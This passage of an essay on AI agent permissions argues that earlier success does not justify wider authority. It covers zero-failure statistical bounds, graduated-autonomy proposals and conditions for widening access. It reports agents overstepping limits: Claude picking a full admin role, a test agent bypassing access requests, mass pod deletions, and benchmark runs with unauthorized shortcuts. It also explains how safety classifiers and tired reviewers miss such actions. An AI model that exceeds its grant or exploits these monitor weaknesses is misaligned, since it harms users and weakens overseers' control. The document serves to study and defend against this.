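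A ceiling on delegation has a drawback when the second agent is a specialist with access that the first lacks. For instance, a deployment agent may hold a credential for the production servers, but under this rule it can use the credential for a delegated job only if the original grant covered deployment. If the developer asked only for a fix to a failing test, the deployment agent has to send the request back to the developer.

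## Why earlier success does not justify wider permissions

A developer who keeps getting an agent's requests will eventually want to stop answering them. Suppose an agent fixing a failing test has taken twenty steps, reading files, editing some of them and running the tests, and the developer has found nothing wrong. If the agent then asks to delete rows from the production database, that request still needs checking, because the earlier steps provide very little evidence about whether the deletion is right.

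### What twenty good steps leave open

The twenty steps are evidence that the agent can read, edit and test code competently. Its permission to delete the rows depends on what the developer has asked for and has the right to permit, not on how good its edits were. Biometric Update's opinion article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, which discusses agents that file access requests, makes the same point about a user's confirmation: "Her 'yes' covers one request, not a role."

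A record of harmless edits is also weak evidence that an agent will handle deletions safely. The main danger in a deletion is that the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy, and an agent that has only edited source files has had no chance to make that mistake. Some crude faults, such as a habit of ignoring plain instructions, would show up in both kinds of work, so the record is some evidence that the agent doesn't have them.

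Conditions can also change during a run. An agent may read only the team's own code for the first twenty steps and then download a package, after which its prompt may contain text from strangers, including a planted instruction. Anthropic gives this risk as the reason its classifier checks a second agent again when that agent reports back. The change can also be innocent, as when somebody edits a configuration file and the same database command then reaches a different server.

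Finally, a step may have succeeded because the agent overstepped. In an internal case Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked it. Without the block, the billing access would have worked, and anyone who tested it would have counted it as a success. The test agent in the Biometric Update article was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

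Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, measured how often success and overstepping occur together. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92.3% of its runs, but only 39.9% of its runs were both successful and free of unauthorized actions, so more than half of its successes included an overstep. Runs without oversteps succeeded 92.8% of the time, so overstepping did not make success more likely. A developer who saw only the results could not have told which runs included unauthorized actions.

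These tasks are a stress test, and Cao and colleagues don't present the rates as estimates for ordinary use. They checked 20 tasks by hand and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, although they observed a clean, successful run on 86% of the tasks they analyzed across the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overstepping across the 24 configurations in their own benchmark.

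### The zero-failure bound

A clean record does limit how bad the agent can plausibly be. Let *p* be the chance that a step goes wrong, and assume for now that *p* is the same at every step and that the steps are independent. The chance of *n* clean steps in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Steps without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
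| :- | :- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But twenty steps without a failure can't rule out an unreliable agent, because one that fails on one step in ten on average would complete twenty in a row about 12% of the time.

Small failure rates also add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 steps without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%, and at that rate the next 300 steps would have a 95% chance of including a failure.

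The larger the possible loss, the longer the clean record needs to be before an agent can stop asking for approval. By the earlier rule, asking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the interruption. With the earlier figures, a reviewer catches 17% of unwanted actions and each interruption costs $0.50. If an unwanted action costs $100, asking stops being worthwhile once *p* is below about 2.9%, which takes about 100 clean trials to establish. If it costs $10,000, *p* has to be below about one in 3,400, which takes about 10,200 clean trials, so twenty trials are too few in either case.

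The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and finds nothing wrong in 300 requests, the 1% bound applies only to failures the reviewer would have caught. The bound for all failures is about 7% (1% divided by 0.136). A record of approvals is therefore much weaker evidence than a record of outcomes that someone checked afterwards.

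### Why the bound fails for a single run

The steps in one run share a prompt, a request and the agent's understanding of both, so they are not independent trials. If that understanding is wrong, the mistake may stay hidden until a step depends on it. For example, an agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy can make twenty good edits before a deletion exposes the mistake.

If every run were either good or bad throughout, a clean start would be reassuring about the rest of that run but weak evidence about the agent in general, because the twenty steps would amount to one trial, for which the bound is 95%. Clustering also affects the compounding calculation. If a few very bad runs produced the same 1% average failure rate, fewer than 63% of 100-step runs would contain a failure, but the bad runs would contain many.

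Experiments show some of this dependence directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own earlier errors in the prompt makes more. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt reduced the effect, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on older material. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason step by step before answering, so it may matter less for coding agents that do this. The original experiment also used a very simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Taken alone, self-conditioning is a slight reason to trust an agent more when its history contains no errors.

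A correct step can also create the opportunity for an unauthorized one. In the tasks Cao and colleagues designed, a permitted tool call returns a realistic detail that makes a forbidden action look like the natural next step, without instructing the agent to take it. In their example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Because the researchers planted these temptations, the study can't show how often they arise with ordinary tools.

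Early steps are also unrepresentative of the whole run. Agents usually read before they edit, and edit before they deploy or delete, so the most dangerous actions tend to come late. Anthropic reports that in one long-running internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run together) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't describe the earlier steps, but they had presumably gone well enough for somebody to leave the session running.

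The bound also does not carry over to another permission tier, because *n* counts only trials of the same kind of action. The twenty steps in the example include no production deletions, so *n* is zero for deletions, and any failure rate up to 100% is consistent with the record.

### When an earlier approval looks like consent

A model reviewer can make the same mistaken inference. When auto mode's classifier detected a danger but allowed the action, it had usually found something in the session that resembled permission, such as a loosely worded request or earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". The classifier failed to check whether the user had consented to an action that could do that much damage.

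Suppose the developer approves a force-push to the agent's own working branch, which can overwrite only the agent's commits. An hour later, the agent proposes a force-push to main, which could overwrite work by the whole team. Because the two commands are nearly identical, a reviewer that compares only the commands will treat the first approval as a precedent, even though the second push has a different target and could affect more people.

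Hiding the agent's own prose from the classifier doesn't prevent this mistake, because the classifier can still infer a precedent from the user's messages and the earlier tool calls, which remain in its input.

Human reviewers may also trust an agent more because its earlier actions were harmless. The decline in detection among Anthropic's human testers looks like fatigue, but a tester who has just seen fifty harmless commands also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The experiment can't separate tiredness from misplaced trust. This matters because a rest would help a tired reviewer but not one who has concluded that the agent is safe.

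### How supervision changes with experience

People loosen their supervision as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Inside the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest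 tasks doubled.

This is decent evidence that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they notice dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about an action the user hadn't allowed, though the list isn't exhaustive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

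Trust may not entirely explain the increase in automatic approval either. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. And experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway.

Interrupting an agent works well for a bad plan or a wrong edit, because the user can stop the agent and repair the damage. But it works badly for actions that finish before anyone can react, as may happen when an agent sends a command to delete database rows.

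### The case for earned trust

There is a good argument for widening an agent's permissions after it has performed well. Organizations routinely extend people's authority this way, and a company that required a manager's signature for every action by a ten-year employee would waste a lot of both people's time. Understanding AI argues that familiar methods for supervising people should work for agents, and that some should work better. An employer can't easily give a worker separate access rights for every task, but it can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task in its own sandbox, with only what that task needs.

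In a related argument about regulation, Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data suggest that most approvals protect against little. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, asking only about irreversible actions would mean about eight approval requests per 1,000 tool calls. But Claude estimated the figure from the context of each call, and some of the calls may have been simulated. A reversible action can also expose data or interrupt a service before anyone reverses it.

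Never widening permissions also carries a safety risk, because pointless prompts use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. A developer who has approved several hundred harmless test runs should be able to let the agent run those tests without asking.

However, agents differ from employees in two ways. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that an organization's control over its staff relies partly on professional obligations and the prospect of losing pay, a job or a reputation. Agents face no such penalties. Also, an employee with a ten-year record is still the same person, while a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, a good record from the previous model would not have revealed the new one's tendency to exceed its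 authorized tasks.

Even among people, trust earned in one job rarely extends to everything. A company doesn't let a programmer delete customer records just because their last twenty edits were good. Someone responsible for the records decides whether the programmer's job requires that access. This practice is a better argument for expanding an agent's permissions deliberately and within limits than for letting them grow as a run goes well.

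### Proposals for graduated autonomy

Several proposals turn earned trust into explicit levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a matter of how developers design the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organization is willing to accept. Under this definition, an agent could be capable of deleting the right rows and still lack permission because nobody is prepared to answer for a mistake.

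Neither set of levels settles when an agent should move up. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose specific conditions. Their agent starts by observing and then passes through three tiers for each skill. It first writes drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts independently under monitoring. To move up a tier, the skill has to meet these conditions over a batch of consecutive outputs:

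- People corrected a smaller share of outputs than they did three batches earlier.
- The share they corrected is below a set threshold.
- If a validated quality score is available, enough of the outputs pass it.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The agent can't promote itself, but the system demotes it automatically if corrections become too frequent or the work moves too far from what the agent has done before. Promotion is harder than demotion because an unjustified promotion could lead to the loss of a database, while an unnecessary demotion causes some interruptions.

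Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking, so they recommend monitoring the reviewer too, with occasional planted tests. Taken literally, their rule also seems to block the promotion of an agent with a perfect record, because an agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can't improve on zero. Their small proof of concept used one model to score another's text and never tested whether promoted agents behaved safely. Both work for a company, Pheo, that has an interest in the approach.

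*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) likewise assigns trust to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole. A sales agent might assess potential customers on its own but only draft its side of a contract negotiation, even during the same call. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions still require approval, however well the agent performs on other tasks. Agents can't edit the file entries that set their own trust levels, and the version history records every change. The paper doesn't specify how results should raise or lower a skill's trust level.

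*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) instead lets authority rise and fall automatically with a score:

*score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk*

Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the score moves the agent among six levels of authority. With these weights, high trust can make up for high risk. An agent with trust of 0.9, stability of 0.9 and maximum risk scores 0.52, the same as an agent with trust of 0.5, stability of 0.9 and no risk. Past success would count in favor of the next action even if that action were the most dangerous one available. The paper tests the rule only in simulation, doesn't tie the levels to real permissions, and says that the weights weren't calibrated on data.

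Automatic adjustment is easier to defend when little is at stake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, based on evidence such as a reputation score, while permissions in areas like healthcare would adapt to the risk. All permissions would lapse if the agent no longer met the required measures of trust. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at Basware, which sells invoice-processing software, describes a similar scheme with three stages, from advising to acting independently. An agent advances one process at a time and can also be moved back. He warns that someone who has to handle a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime is only clicking. Approvals collected that way would be a poor basis for giving the agent more independence.

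### Conditions for widening permissions

These proposals and the statistics suggest six conditions for widening an agent's permissions legitimately:

- Decided outside the run: somebody with authority over the affected system makes the decision, when no task is waiting for the answer and the agent isn't the one asking.
- Based on a matching record: the evidence covers the same class of action, in similar conditions and with the same model, and somebody checked the outcomes.
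- Limited: the new permission names the action and its targets, and covers no more than the record supports.
- Logged: a record shows who widened the permission, when and on what evidence, and the harness logs each use.
- Expiring: the permission ends on a set date, or sooner if the model, the tools or the environment changes.
- Revocable: somebody can withdraw it at once, without the agent's cooperation.

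The earlier calculation shows that the record has to be longer when more is at stake. For some actions, no practical record will be long enough. Most organizations will never see an agent carry out 10,200 production deletions and would not want to run them as an experiment.

### A widening that meets the conditions and one that does not

Suppose a team's coding agent sometimes needs a new package from the company's internal registry. It asks each time, and the installation runs inside the sandbox. Over several months it makes 300 requests, each in a separate task. Each new package also appears in a pull request, where a colleague checks whether the project needs it. The colleagues find no unwanted packages.

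Separate tasks are much closer to independent trials than steps in one run are, so 1% is a reasonable upper bound on the chance that a package is bad. If the sandbox limits the loss from a bad package to $100, a reviewer who catches 17% of unwanted downloads prevents at most $0.17 of expected loss per question. Each question costs $0.50, so the engineer responsible for the project's dependencies adds a rule that allows these installations without asking and schedules the rule's removal in 90 days.

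After twenty good steps, the developer's agent requests permission to run a deletion through the production database's command-line client. The developer, tired of prompts, sets the harness to stop requiring approval for that client.

| Condition | Package installations | Database commands |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Decided outside the run | By the engineer responsible, after looking at the record | By the developer in the middle of the task, perhaps without authority over live data |
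| Matching record | 300 installations | No deletions |
| Limited | One registry and one project, inside the sandbox | Anything the client can do |
| Logged | The rule, its reason and every use | A line in a settings file, with no reason |
| Expiring | After 90 days, or when the model changes | No end date |
| Revocable | Yes, and the team can remove a bad package | The developer can delete the rule, but the rows may be gone |

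A less serious version of the second case happened to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, in September 2026. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had set a permission to "Always" allow but thought the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta said the agent had stayed within its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt. The permission was broader than Robb realized, and the agent did not need new approval from him when it moved on to closing a sale.

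In the database case, the twenty good steps, together with the sandbox and version control, are a reasonable basis for letting the agent keep editing and testing without interruption. The developer can either refuse the deletion or, if someone with authority over the data agrees, approve a single command that names the rows to delete.
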